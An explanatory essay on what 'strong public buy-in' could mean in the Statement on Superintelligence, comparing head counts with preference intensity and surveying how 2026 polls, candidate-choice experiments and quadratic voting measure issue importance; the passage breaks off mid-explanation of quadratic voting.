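# Preference intensity, issue salience and intense minorities in judging public support for superintelligence

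## What "strong public buy-in" leaves undecided

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that substantially exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies aim to build it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence, signed by scientists, religious leaders, politicians and entertainers. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and until there is "strong public buy-in."

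Public buy-in here means the public support that the Statement requires before the prohibition ends. "Strong" could mean that many people give this support, or that the people who give it care a great deal. When a large group mildly wants one thing and a smaller group badly wants the opposite, each side's support is strong in only one of these senses. The political scientist Robert Dahl described this case in 1956 as a difficulty for majority rule in general.

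### The Statement and its conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence is one sentence long. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and before there is "strong public buy-in." The full sentence appears in the launch announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to March 2026. Plex (2025) had posted the same wording on an online forum by 22 October 2025, in *Statement on Superintelligence*. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the AI Safety Newsletter covered the letter. They include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of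 the founders of modern AI research.

"Not lifted before" makes each condition necessary, but it does not make either one, or even both together, sufficient. The prohibition would stay in place if the public strongly wanted superintelligence but scientists still disagreed about safety, or if scientists agreed but the public remained unenthusiastic. Public indifference would also keep it in place, because people who never form a view have not bought in.

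thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* compares the 2025 call for a prohibition with two open letters from 2023. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and proposed no particular measure. Unlike the pause, the 2025 prohibition has no time frame. Ending it would depend partly on public opinion, so somebody would eventually have to say what state of opinion is sufficient.

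They would also have to say what the public was agreeing to. Hardin defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The Statement's preamble is stricter, defining it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks." A system that beat everyone at mathematics, law and chemistry but negotiated badly might meet Hardin's definition but not the Statement's. Both definitions set a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that could equal human reasoning. AGI may be close. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify.

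### Many supporters, firm supporters, or supporters who rank the issue high

There is no threshold in the Statement, in its preamble or in the launch announcement. At least three readings of "strong" fit the words.

"Strong public buy-in" could mean that many people support superintelligence, perhaps two-thirds or four-fifths of adults, however strongly they feel about it. The launch publicity favors this reading, since Hardin pairs the Statement with a US poll in which 64 percent opposed developing superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe, one of several recent US polls with majorities against building it. "Strong" could also mean that supporters are firm: they much prefer having superintelligence to not having it, and bad news would not easily change their minds. The everyday sense of "buy-in" favors this second reading, since someone who has bought in to a plan does more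 than accept it without objecting. Or it could mean that supporters rank the issue as high as wages and health care, so that a politician who ignored them would suffer politically.

A public can satisfy one reading of "strong public buy-in" and fail another. If 80 percent of people tell a pollster "yes, I suppose so" and soon forget the question, support is widespread, but it is not firm and the issue is not a priority for supporters. If the public splits 52 to 48 and the 52 percent are passionate, support is firm but the majority is narrow. Support could also be both widespread and firm among people who vote entirely on the cost of housing.

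All three readings are incomplete because they cover only supporters. If 70 percent firmly favor building superintelligence, "strong public buy-in" applies equally well whether the other 30 percent are indifferent or expect the project to kill their children.

Some vagueness is normal in a public appeal. The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that any workable version of the Statement "would not feel nice to sign," and added that a plain "we shouldn't do this ever" would have troubled him less than a prohibition with a condition for ending it. He had the safety condition in mind, but the same objection applies to buy-in. In the exchange, which thezvi recounts, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labor before anyone had defined "child" or "labor." That seems a fair defense of signing, but someone still has to define "strong public buy-in"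 later. Legislators who wrote child labor laws had to pick an age, and that age determined which children the law protected.

A commenter under the same post asked whether any technology had ever met the two conditions, listing fire, the printing press, cars, television and cellphones. For buy-in, the answer depends heavily on what "strong" means. Cellphones probably qualify if a majority only had to be content to see them arrive. But it is hard to think of any technology that, before it existed, a majority wanted so much that getting it was one of their main political concerns. Requiring that level of support would come close to a permanent ban.

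So far the people working out the details have concentrated on safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, called it simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the public. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues quote both of the Statement's conditions, then describe a treaty that could implement such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 arithmetical operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The halt would last until development can go ahead without catastrophic risk, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. Setting an equally exact threshold for public buy-in would require deciding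 whose opinions to count, such as only Americans' or everyone's, and what to measure in them.

### A ban with no public condition

The best-known proposal on superintelligence in the US Congress avoids this difficulty because it sets no condition about public support. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill on 23 September. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

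Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary they published, list five measures:

- a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence;
- a pause on advanced AI;
- a new cabinet-level agency;
- penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies;
- a US policy of seeking similar bans abroad.

The list contains no provision for lifting the ban and does not include public support as a condition for anything. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, includes the word "permanently."

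The pause on advanced AI is temporary, but the public has no direct part in ending it either. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems that took 10^25 or more operations to train, and would end once the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

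The bill's definition of superintelligence is also broader than the Statement's. It covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, so a system that only equals human performance could qualify. It separately covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

In the September announcement, Sanders said that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future." But the bill has no special mechanism for finding out what they want. Its permanent ban would have no expiry date, but a later Congress could repeal it like any ordinary US statute. Public opinion would therefore affect the ban as it affects most laws, through elections in which each vote counts the same however strongly the voter feels. The Statement calls for "strong" public buy-in, which is a higher standard than this, though exactly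 what "strong" means is unclear.

### Direction, intensity, importance, salience and stakes

"Caring about an issue" can mean any of five distinct things, and much of the argument over buy-in goes wrong because people switch between them.

*Direction* is which side of a question a person is on, and *preference intensity* is how much they want one outcome over another. Two neighbors might both oppose building superintelligence, but one would be mildly relieved to hear of a ban, while the other would give up a year's pay to get one. Their preferences have the same direction but very different intensities, and a yes-or-no vote would count them the same.

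*Attitude importance* is how much a person says an issue matters to them personally. It often goes together with intensity, so the two are easy to confuse. But a machine-learning researcher might think about superintelligence every day, call it the issue that matters most to her, and still have almost no preference for one outcome over the other, because she considers the benefits and dangers nearly equal. Nor can we tell which side someone is on from how important the issue is to them. Two of her colleagues may be just as absorbed in the subject, one wholly for building superintelligence and one wholly against.

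*Issue salience* is how much an issue occupies people's thoughts or affects their votes at a given time. After a frightening accident, everyone may talk about AI for two weeks without anyone changing sides, so salience can rise sharply while the direction of opinion stays the same. Intensity can be high while salience is low. The neighbor who would give up a year's pay for a ban may still vote on rent this November, because the candidates differ on rent and agree about AI. An issue can also be important to someone without being salient. If the researcher's mother falls ill, hospital funding may occupy the researcher's thoughts and decide her vote for some months, although she would still say that superintelligence matters more to her than any other issue.

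*Stakes* are how much a decision would affect a person's interests, whether or not the person knows or cares. A payroll clerk who has never thought about AI has large stakes if superintelligence would end her job. But she has no preference about it, strong or weak, would tell a pollster that the issue does not matter to her, and does not think about it on election day. Stakes also do not determine which side a person takes, even when the person understands them well. A radiologist who expects to lose his career to AI may favor building it because he thinks patients will do better.

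The mismatch can also run the other way, as when a comfortable retiree with little to gain or lose at work is furious about superintelligence. But many signatories of the Statement fear human extinction, and if they are right, nobody's stakes are small.

### Two societies of a hundred people

Imagine two societies of 100 people, each deciding whether to build superintelligence. Suppose we can measure what each person would gain or lose in units that are worth the same to everyone. This is a large assumption, because nobody has a way to measure one person's gain against another's. Suppose also that people know what they stand to gain or lose and care in exact proportion to it, so that preference intensity matches stakes.

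In society A, 60 people would gain 1 unit each from building superintelligence and 40 would lose 5 units each. The 60 might be customers who get somewhat cheaper services, and the 40 might be workers who lose their livelihoods. In society B, 60 people would lose 1 unit each and 40 would gain 5 each. The 60 might find the new world a little worse to live in, while the 40 have illnesses that superintelligence would cure. Even Casar, while proposing the ban, spoke to reporters of AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs," Roll Call reported.

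| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from building | 60 people, 1 unit each | 40 people, 5 units each |
| Lose from building | 40 people, 5 units each | 60 people, 1 unit each |
| Head count | 60 to 40 for building | 60 to 40 against building |
| Sum of gains and losses | 60 − 200 = −140 | 200 − 60 = +140 |
| Result by head count | Build | Do not build |
| Result by sum | Do not build | Build |

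Counting people and summing gains give different results in both societies. In each, the 40 are an intense minority, meaning the smaller side of a question whose members care much more about it than the larger side does. The intense minority wants to stop superintelligence in society A and build it in society B. So the principle that strong feeling should count does not by itself favor prohibition or development. Someone who adopts the principle because they like its result in society A has to accept its result in society B too, or find another reason to treat the two differently.

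Neither society has buy-in that is strong in every sense, because supporters of building superintelligence are a lukewarm majority in society A and are passionate but outnumbered in society B.

Requiring a larger majority raises how much each person in the minority must have at stake for the minority to outweigh the majority. Suppose a share *m* of the public is in the majority, with 1 unit at stake each, and everyone else has *r* units at stake. The minority has more at stake in total whenever *r* × (1 − *m*) is greater than *m*, or equivalently when *r* is greater than *m* / (1 − *m*). With a majority of 60 percent, this happens when each person in the minority has more than 1.5 times as much at stake. If each has five times as much at stake, the majority must be more than five-sixths of the public, or at least 84 people in 100, for a head count and a sum of stakes to favor the same side.

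A rule that kept the prohibition until 84 people in 100 supported building would protect the 40 losers in society A, as well as opponents in any society who cared up to five times as much as supporters. It would not help the 40 in society B. They are the only supporters there, so the prohibition would stay, at a net loss of 140 units.

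## How surveys measure importance and salience, and what they show for AI

In the example of the two societies of 100 people, everyone's gains and losses were already known. For a real public, surveys have to measure them. Pollsters can find out which side people are on with a single question, and several have done so for superintelligence. Measuring how much people care is harder, and the usual ways of asking give very different answers. In 2026, the share of Americans for whom AI or its data centers mattered a great deal was 1 percent in one poll and over half in another.

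### Which side Americans are on

The 64 percent in the Statement's launch publicity comes from a survey of 2,000 US adults that the Future of Life Institute commissioned in autumn 2025. It is the share who said either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 percent backed fast, unregulated development. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found 68 percent on the same side in September 2026, and the communications firm Bryson Gillette found 58 percent that autumn. Three different organizations ran these polls, so the differences between their results are not evidence of a trend.

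The 64 percent includes both people who want superintelligence as soon as it is safe and people who never want it. This difference matters for buy-in because, if scientists reached the consensus that the Statement requires, the first group might well support building it, while the second would not.

The direction of opinion also depends heavily on what the pollster asks about. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters that the polling firm Echelon Insights ran for the news outlet, found that 38 percent thought AI would on balance help humanity, 39 percent thought it would harm humanity and 23 percent were unsure. Americans are far less divided about having an AI data center nearby. In a September Quinnipiac University poll reported in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 72 percent opposed one in their community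 and 21 percent supported it. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI even if these slowed development.

For the smaller side on superintelligence to outweigh the larger one, its members would have to care more. If everyone outside the 64 percent wants to build superintelligence now, the formula for intense minorities implies that each of them would need to care more than 1.8 times as much as each opponent (0.64 divided by 0.36). If only the 5 percent want to build it now and everyone else outside the 64 percent is indifferent, each supporter would need to care almost 13 times as much. None of the four common survey instruments can estimate how much supporters care relative to opponents, so they can't show whether a minority that intense exists.

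### "Strongly" or "somewhat"

The simplest way to ask about preference intensity is to let people say that they "strongly" or "somewhat" favor or oppose something. Its advantage over the other instruments is that a single answer gives both direction and strength.

Puck used such a scale to ask about Donald Trump's handling of artificial intelligence. 14 percent of respondents strongly approved and 38 percent strongly disapproved. Another 26 percent somewhat approved or somewhat disapproved, and 22 percent were unsure. At face value, twice as many people had strong feelings as mild ones.

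But the same respondents also answered a question about soccer, and the results were almost exactly the same as for AI. FIFA, which runs the World Cup, had lifted an American player's suspension after Trump called its president. On whether Trump should have intervened, 13 percent strongly approved, 38 percent strongly disapproved and 22 percent were unsure. Yet two-thirds of respondents were not following the tournament closely. Most likely, both sets of answers mostly reflected feelings about Trump, since 51 percent strongly disapproved of his performance overall. Respondents can easily choose "strongly" to support their side, even on an issue they will soon forget.

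Much of the strong feeling about AI disappears when the question doesn't mention Trump. In a July 2026 survey, Pew Research Center (2026), a nonpartisan polling organization, asked adults which party they agree with on various policies. The shares who strongly agree with either party add up to 47 percent on abortion, 43 percent on immigration and 17 percent on AI. The scale measures agreement with parties, so it would miss someone who cares intensely about AI but thinks both parties are wrong about it.

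The scale also has no units, so the answers don't show how much stronger a preference "strongly" indicates than "somewhat" does. Suppose 55 percent somewhat favor building superintelligence and 45 percent strongly oppose it. The opponents care more in total only if "strongly" means a preference more than 1.22 times as strong as "somewhat" (55 divided by 45). Two people who both answer "strongly" may also mean different things by it.

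### Rating the importance of each issue

Pollsters can instead ask how important each issue on a list is. Asking how important an issue is to the respondent personally measures attitude importance, which psychologists have studied for decades. In *Attitude Strength* (2017), a review of this research, Lauren Howe and Jon Krosnick conclude that people attach importance to an attitude when they connect it with their own interests, their values or groups they identify with. Once they do, they look for information on the subject, resist changing their minds and are more likely to act on what they think.

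If supporters of superintelligence rated the issue as personally very important, it would therefore be fair evidence that their support was firm.

Election pollsters instead ask how important each issue is to a person's vote. EconoTimes reports that AP-NORC, a joint polling operation of the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, asked 1,119 adults this in October 2026. AI was among the most important issues for 35 percent, compared with 85 percent for the economy, 84 percent for the cost of living, 69 percent for health care and 64 percent for the war with Iran. These shares add up to 337 percent, so the average respondent placed more than three of the five issues among the "most important."

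Respondents in other polls also rate many issues as important. At around the same time, Kiley, Shepard and colleagues (2026), in *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*, asked registered voters about their midterm votes for Pew. Majorities called each of six issues very important, from foreign policy at 57 percent to the economy at 84 percent, and the average voter gave that rating to four of the six. Respondents can rate one issue highly on such a scale without rating another lower. Quinnipiac asked about a policy rather than an issue, but 91 percent of its respondents called AI guardrails important, and we learn little about who cares most when nearly everyone gives the same answer.

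The wording of the top answer also matters a great deal. In Pew's survey, 84 percent of voters called the economy "very important". *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib 2026), published later that month, reports that only 50 percent of registered voters called it "extremely important". The economy can hardly have lost so much importance in a few weeks. Health care also scored 50 percent, and the Iran war came third. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad 2026), the polling company Gallup's own account of its October survey, gives the same order, and Khatib's figures probably come from that survey.

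In Gallup's survey, according to EconoTimes, 30 percent of registered voters rated the construction of data centers extremely important to their vote. This figure isn't directly comparable with AP-NORC's 35 percent for AI, because Gallup set a stricter standard, but each can be compared with the same survey's figure for the economy. Gallup's figure for data centers is three-fifths of the 50 percent for the economy, if Khatib's number is indeed Gallup's, while AP-NORC's figure for AI is about two-fifths of its figure for the economy. On this rough comparison, data centers mattered somewhat more to voters than AI did.

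Thomas Leeper and Joshua Robison found in *More Important, but for What Exactly?* (2020) that the issues people rate as important carry little extra weight when they choose between candidates. This can be reconciled with Howe and Krosnick's findings. Someone who cares about AI can write to a newspaper about it but still have no good way to vote on it, because each candidate also comes with a party and positions on many other issues. People may also be poor judges of what influences their votes.

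CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports from exit polls in the November 2026 midterms that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue. Most Republicans opposed having a new data center in their area, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests a reasonable explanation, which is that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers and so differed little on the issue.

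Reason's own headline claim, that a majority of voters called data centers a top issue, is weaker because that majority combines people who answered "crucial" with those who answered "major factor", and a voter can consider many issues major factors.

### Choosing one top issue

For the most-important-problem question, pollsters ask people to name the top problem or issue, so respondents cannot call every issue important. Some pollsters supply a list, and others let respondents answer in their own words.

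Puck asked people to choose "the biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16, and 2 percent chose AI while 29 percent chose the cost of living. In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts which issue Congress should make a top priority, and 1 percent chose AI. In an October NBC News poll cited by Reason, 3 percent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue.

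The Republican polling firm Cygnal got a similar result after the election. Its founder, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar that among the things that drove people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option," at 1 percent. Mills (2026) adds in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. In August, before the election, Cygnal's *What Is a Populist?* (2026) had listed data centers among the forces shaping the midterm electorate.

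A forced-choice question records only each person's top issue, so someone who puts AI second out of 16 issues counts the same as someone who has never thought about it. Allowing a second choice doubled AI's share in both surveys that did so, to 4 percent in Puck's and 2 percent in Navigator Research's. Those shares are still small, but so are the shares for many issues that people plainly care about. In Navigator Research's survey, education, housing and abortion were each the first choice of 1 percent of voters, which does not mean that the other 99 percent in those districts are indifferent to these issues.

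Results also depend on which issues the pollster lists. Navigator Research did not offer AI as an option in any of its four earlier surveys, from February 2025 to February 2026, so respondents could not choose it however worried they were. Even when AI is listed, people worried about it may choose another issue. A bookkeeper who fears losing her job to AI may choose "jobs and the economy," and a man who blames a data center for his electricity bill may choose "cost of living." Reason uses this argument to discount NBC's 3 percent. The argument is probably right about some voters, but campaigners for almost any cause could use it to claim some of the people who chose "cost of living."

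The political scientist Christopher Wlezien made a more basic criticism in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005). The most-important-problem question mixes how important an issue is with how much of a problem it currently is. A voter may believe that defense is a government's most important job but never mention it in peacetime, because nothing is wrong with it. Wlezien found that much of the change in answers over time follows changes in conditions, so it may be a poor measure of changes in importance.

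Pew's older results fit this. The share of registered voters who most wanted to hear candidates talk about an economic issue rose from 20 percent in June 2002 to 55 percent by early October. People depended on their wages about as much in October as in June, so the economy probably looked worse or the campaign had made it more prominent. Similarly, the share naming gas or energy prices fell from 12 percent in August 2006 to 1 percent in June 2018, although Americans were still driving.

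Wlezien's criticism applies especially to superintelligence because it does not exist yet. A woman who believes that it could kill her children in ten years may still sincerely say that the biggest issue facing the country today is the cost of living. Low scores on this question are therefore poor evidence that people would not mind if somebody built superintelligence, but much better evidence about issue salience. If "strong" buy-in means that supporters rank the issue as high as wages and health care, the United States had nothing close to it in 2026, and the opposition was not strong in that sense either.

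The few people who choose AI as the biggest issue might be the intense minority that matters, but pollsters can say almost nothing about them. Two percent of Puck's sample is about 20 people, too few to break down by age or party, and their choice does not show whether they want more AI or less.

### Answers in people's own words

An open question comes closest to measuring what is on people's minds, because it doesn't give them a list of issues to choose from. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports a July 2026 Pew survey of 3,554 adults that compared the two formats. About half of them said in their own words which one issue they would most like congressional candidates to talk about. The other half chose from a list of five issues plus "other."

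| Issue | Own words | From a list |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Healthcare | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not offered |
| No answer or unsure | 27% | 2% |

People chose healthcare almost five times as often when they saw it on a list as when they had to think of an issue themselves. Part of the reason is that over a quarter of those without a list gave no issue, while nearly everyone with a list chose one. But this explains only a little of the gap, because among people who did name an issue, healthcare's share was still only about 6 percent without the list, against 19 percent with it. A list reminds people of issues they care about but were not thinking of.

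AI, however, was not on the list. Anyone who wanted to hear about it had to choose "other" and type it in, and miscellaneous answers came to just 3 percent. Only the open question could produce a figure for AI, and that figure was 2 percent for technology and AI combined. Daniller and colleagues' summary table leaves out anything below 4 percent, so someone who read only that table would not learn that anyone had raised the subject.

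It is hard to say whether the list would have had the same effect on AI as it did on healthcare. Puck's longer list included AI, which also got 2 percent there. The two polls are not directly comparable, because Puck asked about the biggest issue facing the country and Pew asked what candidates should talk about. Still, they suggest that AI is not simply an issue people forget until a pollster mentions it.

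Open questions also favor issues that are easy to name. Respondents can quickly think of "prices," but a vague unease about machines that might one day outthink everybody is harder to put into a short answer. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on several 2026 campaigns, said at the same webinar as Buchanan that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI." He said they felt that the world was moving too fast and slipping out of their control. A pollster's coder might put an answer like that under AI, the economy or "other."

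One remedy is to let people name more than one issue. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 1,146 adults to name the five most important problems for the government to work on in the coming year. Unlike most other formats, this one lets someone whose fourth concern is AI say so. It does not show how far apart the first and fourth concerns are. Some surveys give people a fixed number of points to divide among issues, which is meant to measure that gap.

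### From 1 percent to over half

Set side by side, the 2026 figures look as if they came from different countries.

| Survey | Subject | What respondents did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | AI | Chose one top priority for Congress | 1% |
| Cygnal, November, via Mills | AI | Said what drove their vote | 1% |
| Puck, July | AI | Chose the country's biggest issue | 2% |
| Pew Research Center, July | Technology or AI | Named one issue in their own words | 2% |
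| NBC News, October, via Reason | AI data centers | Named the most important issue | 3% |
| Gallup, October, via EconoTimes | Building data centers | Rated it "extremely important" to their vote | 30% |
| AP-NORC, October, via EconoTimes | AI | Placed it among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| Exit polls, November, via CBS News | AI data centers | Called them a major factor in their vote | Over half |

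Nearly all of the spread comes from the question format. AI gets 2 percent when people must choose one issue and 35 percent when they can rate many issues as among the most important, and neither figure involves data centers. Asking about data centers instead of AI makes little difference when the format is similar. When people choose one issue, AI gets 1 or 2 percent and data centers get 3, and with samples of this size a one-point gap could be chance. When people rate each issue, data centers come slightly behind AI, although they do better relative to the economy.

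Gallup also asked about data centers and got 30 percent, so their unpopularity alone does not explain the exit poll's high figure. The exit poll used the phrase "major factor," which is easier to agree to than Gallup's "extremely important," and it covered only people who voted. Those voters had also just been through a campaign in which data centers were a prominent topic, with local measures against them on some ballots. These surveys cannot separate the effects of the threshold, the sample and the campaign.

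"AI barely registers with voters" and "AI was a major issue for most voters" can both come from sound polling, so each side in a debate about buy-in can cite the question format that suits it. It is more sensible to compare AI with other issues within the same survey. AI trailed the leading issues in every format. They were chosen about fifteen times as often as AI when people could choose only one issue, and about two and a half times as often when people could choose many.

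Even a perfect measure of how much people care about data centers would be a poor guide to how much they care about superintelligence. Mills reports that people objected to data centers because of electricity bills, water use and the local environment. In focus groups, some called the buildings "soulless." Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued that wider anxieties about AI also influenced how people saw data centers. A voter who calls data centers a major factor may therefore be thinking about superintelligence or about their electricity bill.

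### Who cares most

The best figures by party measure the direction of opinion rather than its intensity. Kiley and colleagues found that 75 percent of Democratic voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers in their area. Among Republican voters, 44 percent disliked such officials, 14 percent liked them, and the rest had no strong reaction either way. Democrats were more united, but individual Democratic opponents did not necessarily care more than Republican ones.

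Comparisons of importance ratings between parties should account for how highly each party rates issues in general, but commentators seldom do this. Saad reports that Democrats placed greater importance than Republicans on most issues in Gallup's October survey. Kiley and colleagues also found that supporters of Democratic candidates were 17 points more likely than supporters of Republican candidates to be extremely motivated to vote. Democrats could therefore rate AI higher than Republicans do simply because they rate most issues higher. To find out whether AI matters especially to one party, an analyst would have to compare that party's rating of AI with its ratings of other issues.

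When Pew asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 51 percent said neither, the highest share for any of 12 policy areas. The next highest was 33 percent, for the budget deficit. This may help explain why AI influenced so few votes, since most people had no party to reward for its position.

The evidence on age and occupation is mostly anecdotal. Mamo described stress among young union members in Michigan, who feared for the careers they were just starting, and Persily had heard similar worries from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. Both were describing people they had met, so neither could say how common these worries were or how they compared with older workers' worries.

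No published survey appears to have reported how strongly people on each side of the superintelligence question hold their views. Polls about superintelligence report which side people are on, while polls about importance cover AI in general or data centers and have different respondents, so the results cannot be combined to show how much each side cares. If 64 percent oppose building superintelligence without proof of safety, and 35 percent of a different sample call AI one of the most important issues in their vote, the 35 percent could consist almost entirely of opponents or include nearly everyone who wants to build it.

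The missing survey would not be difficult to run. A pollster would ask whether people want superintelligence built, under what conditions, and how important the issue is to them personally, then publish the importance ratings separately for supporters and opponents. The sample would have to be large because so few people support rapid development. At 5 percent, a sample of 1,000 would include only 50 of them, compared with 500 in a sample of 10,000. The survey would also have to cover other countries if "public" in the Statement means more than Americans. Even then, it would show only which side had more people who say they care. Until someone runs it, nobody knows whether the American public looks more like society A or society B.

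## Measures that make people trade one issue against another

Even a survey that reported importance separately for supporters and opponents of superintelligence would have to rely on people's own reports of how much they care. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), for example, respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with bans on artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, data centers big enough to train it, and sentient machines. Someone mildly uneasy about AI could give all three bans a 7, because they wouldn't have to give anything up to do so.

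People have reasons to overstate how much they care about an issue. *Who cares?* (Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten, 2024) gives the example of Democrats who do not care much about abortion but report strong support for abortion rights because that is what strong Democrats are supposed to think. Other people are sincere but have never compared one issue with another, so they call each one very important. Either way, many answers end up at the extremes of the scale. When Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues asked Americans about ten policies on a seven-step scale in *Quadratic voting in the wild* (2017), 13 percent of one group gave the most extreme answer on at least eight of them. Some of them may have cared that much about eight policies, but their answers don't show which mattered most to them.

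Researchers have tried to limit exaggeration by making strong answers use up more of a fixed supply of points, or by asking people to choose between packages that each lack something they want. Both methods imitate politics, where someone who spends Saturday at a protest about AI has to miss one about rents that day.

### Choosing between candidates

In *A Choice-Based Measure of Issue Importance in the Electorate*, Hanretty, Lauderdale and Vivyan (2019) infer how important issues are to people from their choices between imaginary candidates, instead of asking them directly. In January 2018 they surveyed 6,070 British adults, using a bank of 34 issues with five possible policies for each. Each respondent first picked a preferred policy on seven issues. The researchers then showed the respondent two candidates with randomly assigned policies on three of those seven issues. The respondent voted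 for one or said "not sure," and did this three times.

If people who want close ties with the European Union keep rejecting candidates who would cut those ties, even when the candidates agree with them about farm subsidies and foreign aid, the EU must matter more to their decisions than the other two issues. Each person makes only three choices, too few to reveal their priorities, so Hanretty and colleagues pool everyone's choices. They place the five policies on each issue along a line, at the distances that best explain the choices. An issue's importance score is the average distance between the positions of two randomly chosen citizens.

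The death penalty scored 0.85, about level with Britain's relationship with the EU at 0.84, while international trade came last at 0.30. Britain abolished the death penalty for murder in 1969, and hardly any politician had raised it in the 2017 election apart from the leader of one small party. Six months earlier, when the same respondents named the most important issue in their own words, 31 percent said Europe and 13 percent said terrorism, after three attacks in four months. Unlike a question about the top issue, choices between candidates can also reveal issues that would change votes if parties took opposite sides on them, and AI could well be one.

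The method gives low scores to issues on which almost everyone agrees, though, even when people feel strongly about them, and this matters for judging public buy-in. Respondents heavily punished candidates who would privatize the National Health Service, yet the issue came only 23rd out of 34 because almost everyone agreed about it. With only two positions on an issue, the score is 2 × (share on one side) × (share on the other) × (distance between them). A 64 to 36 split gives 0.46 times the distance, and a 95 to 5 split gives 0.095 times, so one issue could score almost five times as high as another even if people felt equally strongly about both. Superintelligence would therefore look unimportant if nearly the whole public passionately wanted it.

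The basic score also cannot reveal an intense minority. Because the distance between two positions is the same in both directions, the model treats people on each side as equally bothered by losing. Hanretty and colleagues let the weights vary by age, sex, education and attention to politics. Letting them also vary by which side a person is on would be a natural extension, and the most useful one for superintelligence.

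*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies a similar design to AI. Respondents in several countries judged regulatory proposals that combined a goal (safety or innovation), a regulator (public or private) and a level (national or international). They generally preferred safety, public oversight and international rules. But these trade-offs are all within AI policy. A respondent who always chooses safety over innovation may still be unwilling to give up any reduction in rent for it. A researcher would have to include superintelligence in candidate packages alongside rent and health care to find out.

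### A price that rises with each vote

Quadratic voting lets people show how strongly they feel about a question by casting more than one vote on it. Each person has a budget of credits to spend across many questions, and casting *v* votes on one question takes *v*² credits, so two votes take 4 credits and five take 25. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) proposes it as a way of making political decisions. It argues that older protections for minorities, such as supermajority rules and rights enforced by judges, work badly, for example by causing gridlock. Unlike a supermajority rule, quadratic voting can help an intense minority on either side of a question.

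In society A, 60 people would each gain 1 unit from superintelligence and 40 would each lose 5. If each supporter buys one vote for 1 credit and each opponent buys five for 25, the project loses by 200 votes to 60. The margin of 140 votes matches the net loss of 140 units. In society B, where the 40 are supporters, the same purchases produce 200 votes for building and 60 against.

Opponents buy exactly five votes because each vote costs more than the one before. The first costs 1 credit, the second 3, the third 5, the fourth 7 and the fifth 9. People keep buying as long as the next vote is worth more to them than it costs. Suppose that one more vote, with its small chance of changing the result, is worth 2 credits to a supporter and 10 to an opponent, who cares five times as much. The supporter stops after one vote because the second would cost 3, and the opponent stops after five because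 the sixth would cost 11.

Let *u* be how much a voter values winning over losing, and *p* the amount by which each extra vote raises the chance of winning. Casting *v* votes has an expected benefit of *puv* and costs *v*². The net benefit is greatest when *v* = *pu*/2, so if *p* is the same for everyone, votes are proportional to *u*.

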